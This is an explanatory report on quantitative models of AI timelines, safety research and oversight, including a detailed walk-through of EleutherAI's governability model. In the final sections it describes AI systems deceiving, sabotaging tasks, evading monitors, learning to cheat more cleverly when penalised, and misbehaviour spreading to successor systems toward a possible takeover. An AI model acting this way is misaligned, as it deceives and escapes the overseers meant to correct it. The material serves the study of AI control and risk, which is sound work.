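In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's newer data showed horizons doubling faster. An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

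The AI Futures Project's August 2026 version, still its latest in late November, relies less on time horizons. The forecasters now give most weight to **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and also use AI companies' revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In a simple three-number version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expects this gain to double every five months and treats an uplift of 20, a gain of 19, as the mark of an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

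The starting value is disputed. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 4 gives a date in autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives one in spring 2030. This range is much narrower than the one METR found for the time-horizon parameter. Both dates assume a constant doubling time, but in the full model the doubling time shortens as full automation approaches.

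Revenue and time horizons are measured, but the level of revenue, uplift or time horizon that would indicate an automated coder is a guess, as are many of the model's assumptions about research taste. Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that all three methods give nearly the same date. Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between three separate models would be, because the methods share the same equations for how software and computing power grow. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model. They also say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

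The August version also simulates the training of the leading AI system, so developers benefit from a new method only after they train a system with it. Previously, a discovery improved the software at once. The change makes the very fastest accelerations less likely.

### When computing power is the limit

Research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Unlimited AI labour might therefore achieve little on a fixed supply of computing power. One common formula, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, is

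research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise output. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). Unlimited labour therefore only doubles research output if ρ = −1, but multiplies it by about 100 if ρ = −0.15, which METR gives as the AI Futures Model's median. There is no ceiling at ρ = 0, and METR adds that the model's plausible range includes zero, so we cannot tell from current estimates whether a ceiling exists.

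Some modellers settle the question by assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes software progress proportional to A^(1−β), with β above zero, times a power of the computing used for experiments. Labour has no effect, so φ is below 1, and the paper states that this rules out a software-only explosion. The assumption suits a study of slower growth in computing, but it means the paper's results cannot count as evidence against an explosion.

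Another limit is that some research steps must wait for others. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* (2026) includes a July 2026 analysis of how this could delay runaway growth even if automation supplied millions of virtual researchers.

METR's model is a useful test of how much results depend on a blow-up. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and lets AI approach but never reach full automation of AI research. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people work on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation, this factor is 100.

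METR says that this structure rules out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs themselves grow that fast, but the result also depends on the parameter values. With other values, the same equations would blow up. Close to full automation, φ is 1 − β plus the product of two parameters, one for returns to labour and one for how quickly automation spreads. METR's ranges keep that product below about 0.23 and β at 0.3 or more, so φ cannot exceed about 0.93.

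Even so, the model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher in most simulations, though METR calls the inputs basically educated guesses. A model without the blow-up can therefore still produce enormous change within a decade, because computing power is growing and AI is already taking over some of the work.

### Safety work and imitation

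A developer that spends a share s of its effort on safety has 1 − s left for capability. If progress is proportional to effort,

dC/dt = (1 − s)C^φ

With φ = 1.2, devoting half the effort to safety delays the blow-up from year five to year ten, but no constant safety share below 100% prevents it.

Progress may not be proportional to effort, though, because researchers who work in parallel can duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. If progress depends on the square root of effort, a developer that moves half its effort to safety keeps about 71% of its speed, and one that moves three-quarters keeps half. A model that assumes proportional progress would then overstate how much safety work slows a developer. But if the people who move to safety are the few whose work everyone else is waiting for, progress could slow by more than their share of the staff suggests.

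Followers can also learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff or studying their products. A modeller can represent this by adding k(c_L − c_F) to the growth rate of the follower's log capability, where c_L and c_F are the log capabilities of the leader and the follower. If the leader is twice as capable and k is 0.5 per year, this adds about 0.35 a year to the follower's log capability. Whether the lead grows or shrinks also depends on how the rivals react to each other.

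### The first equation of the running example

The invented developer's log capability c follows

dc/dt = r_C(1 − s)

with r_C = 1 per year. (This r_C is a growth rate and has nothing to do with the returns to research r.) With no safety work, c rises by 1 a year, so capability multiplies by e, about 2.7, and reaches 148 after five years. With a safety share of 0.2, c reaches 4 after five years, and capability is about 55. With a share of 0.5, c reaches 2.5, and capability is about 12.

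This is the φ = 1 case. Since c is the logarithm of C, its rate of change is dC/dt divided by C. The general equation would therefore be

dc/dt = r_C(1 − s)e^((φ−1)c)

Setting φ to 1 conveniently removes the last factor. The capability equation then cannot produce a blow-up or a slowdown by itself, so if the example later reaches a tipping point, the cause must be in another equation.

The drawback is that the example cannot show AI research speeding up as AI improves, which is one of the main reasons people worry about a race. A year of caution slows the developer by the same amount whether it comes early or late, but with φ above 1 the effect would depend on the growth rate at the time. The example also assumes that computing power never runs short, that progress is exactly proportional to effort, and that safety research never improves products. The developer learns nothing from anyone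 else because it does not yet have a rival.

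## Writing the safety equation and turning the gap into risk

The running example has an equation for capability but none for safety, so it cannot yet show whether a fast developer is in more danger than a slow one. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a simple picture of what the missing equation should describe.

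In this picture, each developer has a **capability frontier**, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a **safety range**, which ends at the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. In the running example, c is the frontier and z is the end of the range, so a positive gap D means the developer has built or deployed a system more powerful than it can handle safely.

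Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that shows where it is, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. In the running example, the developer always knows its gap exactly, which amounts to having a perfect flashlight. A fuller model could treat the ability to detect misbehaviour as a separate stock.

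The picture is deliberately simplified. Carlsmith notes that capability has many dimensions and that danger is a matter of probability, not a single threshold. A commenter on Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety*, accepts a single capability scale in a toy model but doubts the safety range, because an AI system's safety depends on much more than its capability. If two equally capable systems can differ greatly in safety, one number cannot describe which systems a developer can handle safely.

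### What drives safety progress

A modeller who thinks safety depends mainly on laws and institutions might let log safety rise at a fixed outside rate g, whatever the developers do:

dz/dt = g

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to think that part of safety works like this. Democracies need time to deliberate and legislate, and faster AI cannot speed up these processes at will. Better machine learning would also not be enough to produce an agreement between the United States and China that kept the loser of a race from starting a preventive war. With this equation, the gap grows whenever log capability rises faster than g, and developers can do nothing about it except slow down.

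Someone who sees safety mainly as work would tie it to the developer's safety share s:

dz/dt = r_S s

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) supports this view, arguing that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that developers will need several layers of defence and a lot of work on safety infrastructure. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, similarly makes the risk of extinction depend on a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defensive capacity. Leigh expects firms to invest too little in defence, and concludes that the problem is the mix of innovation rather than innovation itself. The equation has the same implication, because a developer that doubles its staff and chips, and so doubles the speed of both kinds of research, reaches each level of capability sooner but with the same gap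 as before.

AI companies often add that better AI helps with safety. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher that would work on **alignment**, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which safe access to more capable AI strengthens safety work. One simple way to write this help is

dz/dt = r_S s + λ dc/dt

where λ (lambda) is the part of each rise in log capability that passes through to log safety. If λ is 0.5, doubling capability raises the level a developer can handle by about 41% with no safety effort at all. Slowing capability then slows safety too, which favours continuing to build. If λ is 1 or more, the gap can never grow.

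### Less time with each generation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing undermines safety research even if that research depends on AI. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, developers replace each generation of systems twice as quickly and have half as long to use it for safety work. They therefore make less safety progress at each level of capability, and less in total before they reach a dangerous level.

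Safety progress per unit of log capability is dz/dt divided by dc/dt. If capability grows twice as fast and safety research at each capability level proceeds at the same pace as before, this ratio halves. This holds even if better AI makes safety research far quicker, because racing still halves the time spent at each level. Automated safety researchers therefore don't answer the argument by themselves. Carlsmith agrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, it matters how much time they have.

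The argument is weaker if safety researchers are short of new systems to study rather than time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, so researchers may soon run out of useful things to learn from the systems they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every six months they learn half of what remains to be learned from a generation of systems. In two years they learn 94% of what there is to learn. If racing cuts the time to one year, they learn 75%, about a fifth less. If learning half takes two years instead of six months, the same cut reduces what they learn from 50% to 29%, about two-fifths less. In the extreme case they learn everything on the first day, and speed makes no difference. The λ term describes that case, since each step in capability adds the same amount of safety however quickly it comes.

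The argument also assumes that racing does not bring in more safety researchers. A race could attract enough money to expand both capability and safety work, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and AI systems away from safety. They point to reports that OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Racing would then lower the safety share s as well as shorten the time available, which is a separate reason for concern.

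### The second equation of the running example

The invented developer's log safety follows the effort-share equation,

dz/dt = r_S s

with r_S = 1 per year. If the developer spent all its effort on safety, the level of capability it could handle would multiply by about 2.7 each year. Subtracting this equation from the one for log capability gives the rate of change of the gap:

dD/dt = r_C(1 − s) − r_S s = r_C − (r_C + r_S)s

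The gap stays constant when the right side is zero, so it closes only if

s > r_C / (r_C + r_S)

With both rates at 1, this break-even share is one half. At a safety share of 0.2, the gap grows by 0.6 a year. After five years it has risen by 3, so a developer that started with no gap has systems about 20 times as capable as it can handle. At a share of 0.6, the gap shrinks by 0.2 a year. Moving effort to safety both slows capability growth and speeds up safety progress.

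The figure of one half comes entirely from setting the two rates equal. If r_S were four times r_C, a share of 20% would be enough, and if it were a quarter of r_C, the developer would need 80%. Estimating r_S would require a way to measure the level of capability a developer can handle safely, which is much harder than timing a task.

The form of the safety equation also matters. The table uses the same capability equation throughout and sets g = 0.4 per year for the fixed rate and λ = 0.5 where capability helps.

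| What drives safety | Yearly growth of the gap when 20% of effort is kept from capability | Share to keep from capability for a constant gap |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed outside rate | 0.4 | 60% |
| Safety effort | 0.6 | 50% |
| Safety effort, helped by capability | 0.2 | 33% |

With a fixed outside rate, it makes no difference whether the people kept from capability work do safety research or go home.

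Tying safety to effort alone keeps the running example simple, but it probably makes long pauses look too good. In the model, a developer that stopped building new systems would make safety progress at full speed forever, without running out of things to learn from its old ones.

### From a gap to a probability

The **hazard rate** h is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The **survival probability** S is the chance of having avoided disaster so far. It starts at 1 and falls according to

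dS/dt = −hS

The solution is S = e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard, the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. A hazard rate of 2% a year for ten years gives X = 0.2 and a survival probability of about 82%. This is slightly more than 1 − 0.2 = 80%, because a disaster in year nine can happen only if there was none in years one to eight.

In the running example, the hazard rate is 0.02 × D per year when the gap is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a developer that starts with no gap and spends 20% of its effort on safety. Its gap grows by 0.6 a year, so its hazard rate rises in a straight line from zero to 6% a year at the end of year five. The area under that line is a triangle:

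X = ½ × 5 × 0.06 = 0.15

Survival is e^(−0.15), or 86%, so the chance of disaster within five years is 14%.

The hazard could instead depend on how many times more capable the systems are than the developer can handle, for example as 0.02 × (e^D − 1). The two rules are almost identical for small gaps, giving a 0.6% and a 0.7% chance of disaster after one year, but after five years they give 14% and 41%. There is little data for choosing between such rules. Leigh points out that the annual risk of a house fire can be estimated from long records, while estimates of species-ending risks rest on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement.

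Once the example includes a rival, one developer's disaster may also harm the other, and this shared hazard affects both developers' choices.

### Dangerous levels and dangerous steps

A hazard that depends on the gap is a **state risk**, because it comes from being at a dangerous level. A laboratory that stores a deadly virus runs this kind of risk every year until it destroys the virus. A **transition risk** comes from moving to a new level. For example, creating the virus may cause an accident, and the chance of one could be the same whether the laboratory creates it this year or next.

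*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies how the speed of technological growth affects the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilisation must pass through two dangerous five-year stages before it reaches a safe one, and that the hazard rate is 1% a year in the first stage and 3% in the second. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the more dangerous stage arrives sooner, but each stage lasts half as long and the chance of survival rises to 90%. Stopping forever in the first stage keeps the hazard at 1% a year, but the chance of survival falls to 37% after a century and approaches zero over time.

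If the same hazards came from the steps themselves, with 0.05 from the first and 0.15 from the second, the probability of survival would be 82% at any speed. Stopping before the first step would avoid both hazards.

An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), covers these cases with one exponent, ζ (zeta). If technology advances at speed v, the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, so

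risk at each level ∝ v^(ζ−1)

At ζ = 0, all risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves that risk. At ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect the risk. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, as might happen if many simultaneous experiments overstretched the people checking them.

When both kinds of risk are present, there can be a safest speed. If being at a level brings a hazard of 1% a year, and moving at v levels a year adds a hazard of 4% × v², the cumulative hazard at each level is 0.01/v + 0.04v. This is lowest, at 0.04, when the speed is half a level a year. It rises to 0.05 at either a quarter of a level or one level a year.

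2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the current version for business readers, quotes that version's conclusion that the safest growth rate is positive if there is any state risk. 2PM infers that slowing technological progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. That follows only if progress is currently slower than the safest speed. In the example just given, cutting the hazard of being at a level from 1% to 0.01% a year would keep the safest speed positive but lower it to one level every 20 years.

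### Whether growth brings safety

Speeding through dangerous stages helps only if a safer one lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect one. In their model, a planner decides at each moment how much consumption to give up for safety. More advanced technology raises both the hazard rate and the amount people could consume. While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up more for safety and the hazard eventually falls. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve proposed for pollution.

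Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough that the total area under its curve is finite. In the 2024 version, whether this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Civilisation has a chance of lasting only if γ is above 1, so that each doubling adds less than the one before.

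As an illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5 and today's hazard rate to about 0.1% a year, which gives a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the other numbers to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

In an interview for Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell says that new goods can also reverse the link between wealth and caution. If growth keeps producing attractive new things to buy, people may become less willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer.

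Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample to the conclusion that faster is safer. In it, safety improves on a fixed schedule that faster technology cannot speed up. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The fixed schedule is much like assuming, in an AI model, that safety progresses at a fixed rate set outside the model.

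Their main result also concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. Slowing AI capability while safety research continues would be a similarly targeted change, so the main result is not a general argument against it.

### When a pause helps

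Suppose the invented developer has a gap of 1 and spends 20% of its effort on safety. It can continue as before, pause capability for a year while everyone works on safety, or stop all work for a year. After either pause, it returns to a safety share of 20%. The table gives the chance of disaster by the time log capability has risen by another 4. For state risk, the hazard rate is 0.02 × D as before. For transition risk, it is 0.025 × D × dc/dt, which has the same value during normal work but is zero when capability is constant.

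| One-year policy | State risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 22% | 22% |
| Pause, with all effort on safety | 15% | 14% |
| Pause, with all work stopped | 24% | 22% |

Without a pause, the gap grows from 1 to 4 in five years. Its average is 2.5, so the cumulative hazard is 0.02 × 5 × 2.5 = 0.25. If everyone works on safety for a year, the gap closes, and that year adds only 0.01 to the cumulative hazard under state risk. The gap then grows from 0 to 3 over the next five years, adding 0.15.

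If all work stops for a year, the gap is still 1 at the end. Under state risk, the developer has spent another year exposed to the risk and gained nothing, whereas under transition risk it has only delayed the same dangers. The difference is greater if work stops permanently, because state risk then continues at 2% a year until a disaster occurs, while transition risk disappears.

A real pause could fall anywhere between these two kinds. If safety research depends heavily on new systems, pausing capability may also halt much of that research. Carlsmith thinks one of the hardest parts of designing a pause is letting alignment research continue while holding capability back.

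Carlsmith also warns that restraint can create an "overhang", a store of progress that is released when the restraint ends, faster than society can adapt. If the invented developer made up its lost year of capability growth the moment a safety-focused pause ended, the chance of disaster would rise by only about one percentage point under either kind of risk. But this estimate assumes that the danger of a step does not depend on how suddenly it comes. With ζ above 1, a sudden jump could add more risk than the pause had removed.

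## Modelling whether oversight keeps up with capability

The developer in the running example always knows the size of its gap, but a real developer has to find out by testing its systems, reading their output and watching them in use. Its ability to do this is a stock that can grow or shrink. Reviewers gain skill with practice and lose it without, and a test written for one generation of systems may miss the faults of the next.

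*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites medical evidence of how such a stock of human skill might shrink. Before several clinics introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies, doctors found them in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, doctors working without the AI found them in 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain part of the fall.

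### Alignment as something to maintain

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe this kind of upkeep with a single equation. Alignment τ (tau) is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely AI systems follow what people intend, and

dτ/dt = T(1 − τ) − ηΔτ

T is the effort people put into steering and checking AI, not trust. Δ (delta) is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, or zero if that difference is negative. η (eta), the strength of drift, is how readily unchecked systems depart from what people want. The first term restores a fraction of the missing alignment, so the same effort achieves less as τ nears 1. The second term removes a fraction of the existing alignment.

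At equilibrium the two terms are equal, so T − Tτ = ηΔτ. Moving the terms with τ to one side gives T = (T + ηΔ)τ, and therefore

τ* = T / (T + ηΔ)

With T = 0.3 and ηΔ = 0.1 per year, alignment settles at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If Δ triples and people check no more than before, it settles at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the tripling is sudden, alignment would still be about 0.64 a year later.

Getting back to 0.75 would require tripling T as well, to 0.9. Catalini and colleagues treat T as a share of people's limited time, so only a tenth would remain for everything else, including the practice that keeps reviewers competent. As long as people keep checking, though, alignment cannot settle at zero in this equation. Δ is a difference between two shares, so it cannot exceed 1, and alignment never settles below T/(T + η).

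That reassurance depends on the form of the drift term. Earlier in the same paper, Catalini and colleagues use an equation in which drift removes ηΔ of alignment a year, however much is left. If maintenance adds a steady 0.2 a year and drift removes 0.1, alignment rises in a straight line to 1. If Δ then triples, drift removes 0.3 a year and alignment falls in a straight line to zero. A wider gap can therefore cause a complete loss of alignment under this equation, but only somewhat less reliable AI under the other. It would be hard to choose between them from data because alignment has no agreed unit.

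Firms might try to narrow the gap cheaply by having AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues argue that this backfires when the two systems share blind spots, which they model by multiplying η by a penalty much larger than 1. If AI checkers halve Δ and the penalty is 4, ηΔ doubles to 0.2, and alignment settles at 0.6 instead of 0.75. With a penalty below 2, the same checkers would have helped, so the warning is plausible but depends on the assumed size of the penalty.

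### Skills that fade without use

Catalini and colleagues have a second equation, for the experience that people need in order to check AI:

change in experience = routine work + practice − d × experience

Experience settles at the combined yearly contribution of routine work and deliberate practice, divided by d, the rate at which experience fades. If routine work contributes 0.4 a year, practice contributes 0.1 and d is 0.1, experience settles at 5. If AI takes over most of the routine work and its contribution drops to 0.1, experience settles at 2. In the model, the resources needed to check a task are inversely proportional to experience, so checking takes 2.5 times as many. Automation therefore widens the gap Δ in two ways, because AI can do more and junior staff do less of the routine work that would have made them expert checkers.

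A better checking tool can have a similar effect. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping its staff in practice against the harm from errors they miss. With a fairly weak automated checker, staff and checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and staff alone detect 75.0% when the checker first breaks down. With a much better checker, they detect 99.3% together, but the organisation stops routine practice, so staff alone detect only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. The organisation then starts rebuilding their skills immediately, and after ten periods the difference in what staff alone detect in the two cases shrinks to 6 percentage points.

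Over a long history, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the better checker and 15.0% with the weaker one, so it is not being careless. Keeping staff ready for a breakdown is a separate goal that requires a reserve of capability. If staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation that needs a capability of 1 throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

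### Growing fast enough

Even a growing stock of reviewers can fall behind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the amount of AI output that needs review with the capacity to review it. If the load grows by a fixed percentage a year and managers add the same number of reviewers every year, the load always overtakes in the end. If capacity also grows by a percentage, h, but the load grows by a larger one, g, the load overtakes after

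ln(starting capacity / starting load) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

years. Suppose the load doubles each year and capacity grows by half. An organisation that starts with twice the capacity it needs has 2.4 years, and one that starts with ten times as much has 8 years.

AI can help with checking too, so oversight might speed up along with capability. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study this with two equations. A share s of AI labour works on oversight V, and the rest works on capability C:

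dC/dt ∝ C^(1−β) × [(1 − s)C]^λ

dV/dt ∝ V^(1−β_V) × [sC]^(λ_V)

Each λ measures how much extra labour helps, and each β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Li and colleagues assume that λ is greater than β, so capability grows to infinity in finite time. As that time approaches, the ratio V/C falls towards zero if λ_V − β_V is smaller than λ − β, and grows without limit if it is larger. The share s changes when capability becomes infinite, but it affects the eventual ratio only if the two differences are equal.

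If capability has the paper's illustrative values, λ = 1.4 and β = 1.01, and oversight has the same λ but gets harder faster (β_V = 1.2), then V/C falls by a factor of about 2.5 each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, whether the share is 10% or 90%. In the running example, by contrast, any share above one half closes the gap, because capability and safety each grow at a steady rate that depends on the share.

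Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a fixed safety budget is useless, because it can still make oversight much better at any date before the blow-up, which a real system would never reach. Avoiding a blow-up would not guarantee good oversight. In one of their examples, capability grows only exponentially and the share of labour diverted from capability to oversight approaches 100%, yet V/C falls towards zero.

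### Misbehaviour that reproduces itself

None of these equations represents misbehaviour leading to more misbehaviour. This feedback is the central idea of EleutherAI's governability model, which divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative pools. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to produce more such work in successor systems. EleutherAI apply this test to tasks rather than whole systems, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

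The model follows these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| q_u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% |
| q_c | Cooperative share, 1 − q_u | 95% |
| q_h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 |
| m_d | Observed problems that nobody has fixed yet | 0.44 |
| m_f | Fixed problems | 0.56 |
| E | Evasion, or whatever keeps misbehaviour unobserved | 1 |

EleutherAI write b, s and e for the last three. They measure these stocks per unit of AI labour, and only their relative sizes matter. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe, and the smaller fraction for which they have a fix, are

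O_obs = (m_d + m_f) / (m_d + m_f + E)

O_fix = m_f / (m_d + m_f + E)

which today come to 50% and 28%.

### AI labour as the clock

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. Its time variable, σ (sigma), is the natural logarithm of AI labour relative to today's level, so σ increases by about 0.69 each time AI labour doubles. A prime, as in q_u′, means change per unit of σ.

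This works because EleutherAI assume that a faster expansion speeds up both pools equally. Let A be all AI labour and A_u its uncooperative part. F_u and F are the new uncooperative labour and all new labour, in relative terms, and Λ is a speed factor that applies to both:

dA_u/dt = ΛAF_u

dA/dt = ΛAF

By the quotient rule, the share q_u = A_u/A changes at a rate of Λ(F_u − q_uF) per year. The clock advances at ΛF per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

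q_u′ = F_u/F − q_u

and Λ cancels. Fast and slow expansions of AI therefore go through the same states on different dates.

### The production equations

Cooperative AI and people sometimes produce uncooperative labour by accident. EleutherAI call this leakage, L, and give each group its own leakage rate:

L = k_c q_c + k_h q_h

The uncooperative pool also reproduces itself at a rate k_u, where 1 means as effectively as the cooperative pool. The total before anyone intervenes is

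G = L + k_u q_u

Developers intercept a fraction O_fix of this, which leaves

F_u = (1 − O_fix)G

Intercepting misbehaviour may destroy the work, as when a filter discards an output, or redirect it, as when retraining produces an equally capable system that behaves well. If δ is the fraction destroyed, new cooperative labour is

F_c = (1 − k_c)q_c + (1 − k_h)q_h + (1 − δ)O_fix G

The three terms are the output of cooperative AI, the output of people, and redirected work. Total production F is F_u + F_c, and the uncooperative share moves towards its share of that total:

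q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

The factor γ (gamma) is greater than 1 because developers replace old systems as well as adding new ones. Since human labour is constant, its ratio to AI labour shrinks:

q_h′ = −q_h

### The monitoring equations

Cooperative AI and people also find problems, at a rate

F_m = c_m(q_c + q_h/a_H)

where c_m is how productive monitoring work is and a_H is how good AI is at it compared with people. Developers then fix known problems at a rate ρ (rho):

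m_d′ = F_m/F − ρm_d − m_d

m_f′ = ρm_d − m_f

The last term in each equation is dilution. If AI labour doubles and nobody does any new monitoring, the existing monitors and fixes cover half as large a share of that labour. These stocks fall behind because AI labour grows, rather than because reviewers forget, as they do in Gan and Gan's model.

Evasion has two sources:

F_E = c_0F + a c_m q_u

E′ = F_E/F − E

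The first source, c_0F, grows with AI labour even if no system is trying to hide, because larger and more complex systems are harder to observe. The second comes from the uncooperative pool, and the parameter a measures that pool's productivity at evasion relative to the cooperative pool's productivity at monitoring. This creates a reinforcing loop in which more uncooperative labour increases evasion, so developers intercept a smaller fraction of misbehaviour and the uncooperative pool grows further.

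### Where the numbers come from

AI systems gathered most of the evidence for the model's settings, and people made the final judgements.

| Setting | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fraction O_obs | 50% | Monitoring experiments and cybersecurity records |
| Fix rate ρ | 1.27 | Falling misbehaviour scores in Anthropic's tests |
| Leakage k_c and k_h | 6.2% | Chosen so that today's 5% share is in equilibrium |
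| Self-reproduction k_u | 1 | Weak theoretical arguments |
| Evasion against monitoring a | 2 | Judgement |
| AI against people at monitoring a_H | 1 | Assumed equal |
| Destroyed fraction δ | 0.7 | Rough weighting of filters and retraining |
| Turnover γ | 1.75 | Pace of major model releases |

The 5% starting share is an observed rate of about 2.5% divided by an observed fraction of about 50%. OpenAI's monitors found deception rates that fell from 4.8% to 1.6% across successive models. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in well under 1% when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI put the observed fraction between 30% and 90%, so the true starting share could be quite different.

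EleutherAI estimated the fix rate from five of Anthropic's model cards, documents that report how a company tested its models. On a fixed audit, misbehaviour scores halved about every four months as new models came out. EleutherAI assume that AI labour doubles every five months. Dividing five months by the unrounded halving time gives a ρ of roughly 1.27.

A falling score may not mean that developers have fixed the problem. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The governability model can represent this as a lower observed fraction, but the fix rate estimated from the scores would still be too high.

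### From 5% to 25%

With the central settings, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles near 25%. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that point and 20% more than five years after it. EleutherAI call any share above 10% high-risk, though they describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

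Anyone can check the 25% by hand. Once human labour is negligible and the share is 25%, leakage adds 0.062 × 0.75 ≈ 0.05 and self-reproduction adds 0.25, so G is about 0.30. Evasion has grown by then, so developers observe about 34% of misbehaviour and have a fix for only 19%, which leaves F_u at about 0.24. Destroyed work has lowered total production F from 1 to 0.96, and 0.24/0.96 is 25%, so the share stays at 25%.

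The pull back towards 25% is weak because, at any share between 20% and 80%, the uncooperative pool's share of new production is within one percentage point of its existing share. A small change in the settings can therefore move the equilibrium a long way. Raising leakage alone from 6.2% to 9% sends the share to 100%. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a summary for general readers, also warns that small changes can tip the central path into a full takeover.

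EleutherAI then ran the model many times with random values for seven uncertain settings. In 35% of these sampled worlds, the share ended below 10%. That figure depends on the ranges they sampled, so it is not the probability that things will go well. For example, they drew 18% of the values for AI leakage from a range of 22% to 95%, to include worlds in which alignment is very hard. At the central fix rate, the share cannot end below 10% in any of those worlds. Leaving them out would raise the 35% to about 43%.

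Several single changes would be enough to keep the central path under 10%:

| What changes | How much |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, relative to AI development | About 3 times as much |
| Rate of fixing known problems | About 6 times as fast |
| Leakage from cooperative AI | About half |
| Self-reproduction of the uncooperative pool | About 30% less effective |

Raising the fix rate helps only up to a point, because developers can fix only what they have observed. Even an extremely high rate leaves the share at about 8%. Changes to the human workforce, such as less leakage from people, make no lasting difference, because people's relative contribution shrinks towards zero under the equation for q_h. EleutherAI conclude that the world invests too little in safety and suggest roughly tripling that investment.

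### The assumption behind the rise

Most of the rise from 5% to 25% comes from self-reproduction. Today people do most of the work of building AI, so the uncooperative pool's self-reproduction contributes 0.05 out of total production of about 6. Once people contribute a negligible amount, the same 0.05 is out of a total of about 1. If the uncooperative pool could not reproduce itself, leakage alone would produce a share of at most about 5%.

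EleutherAI treat all the misbehaviour developers observe today as if it reproduced itself. They acknowledge that this is inaccurate, but expect it to become more accurate as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that leading models could not yet replicate autonomously, though misbehaviour could also spread in other ways, such as through the data developers use to train later models.

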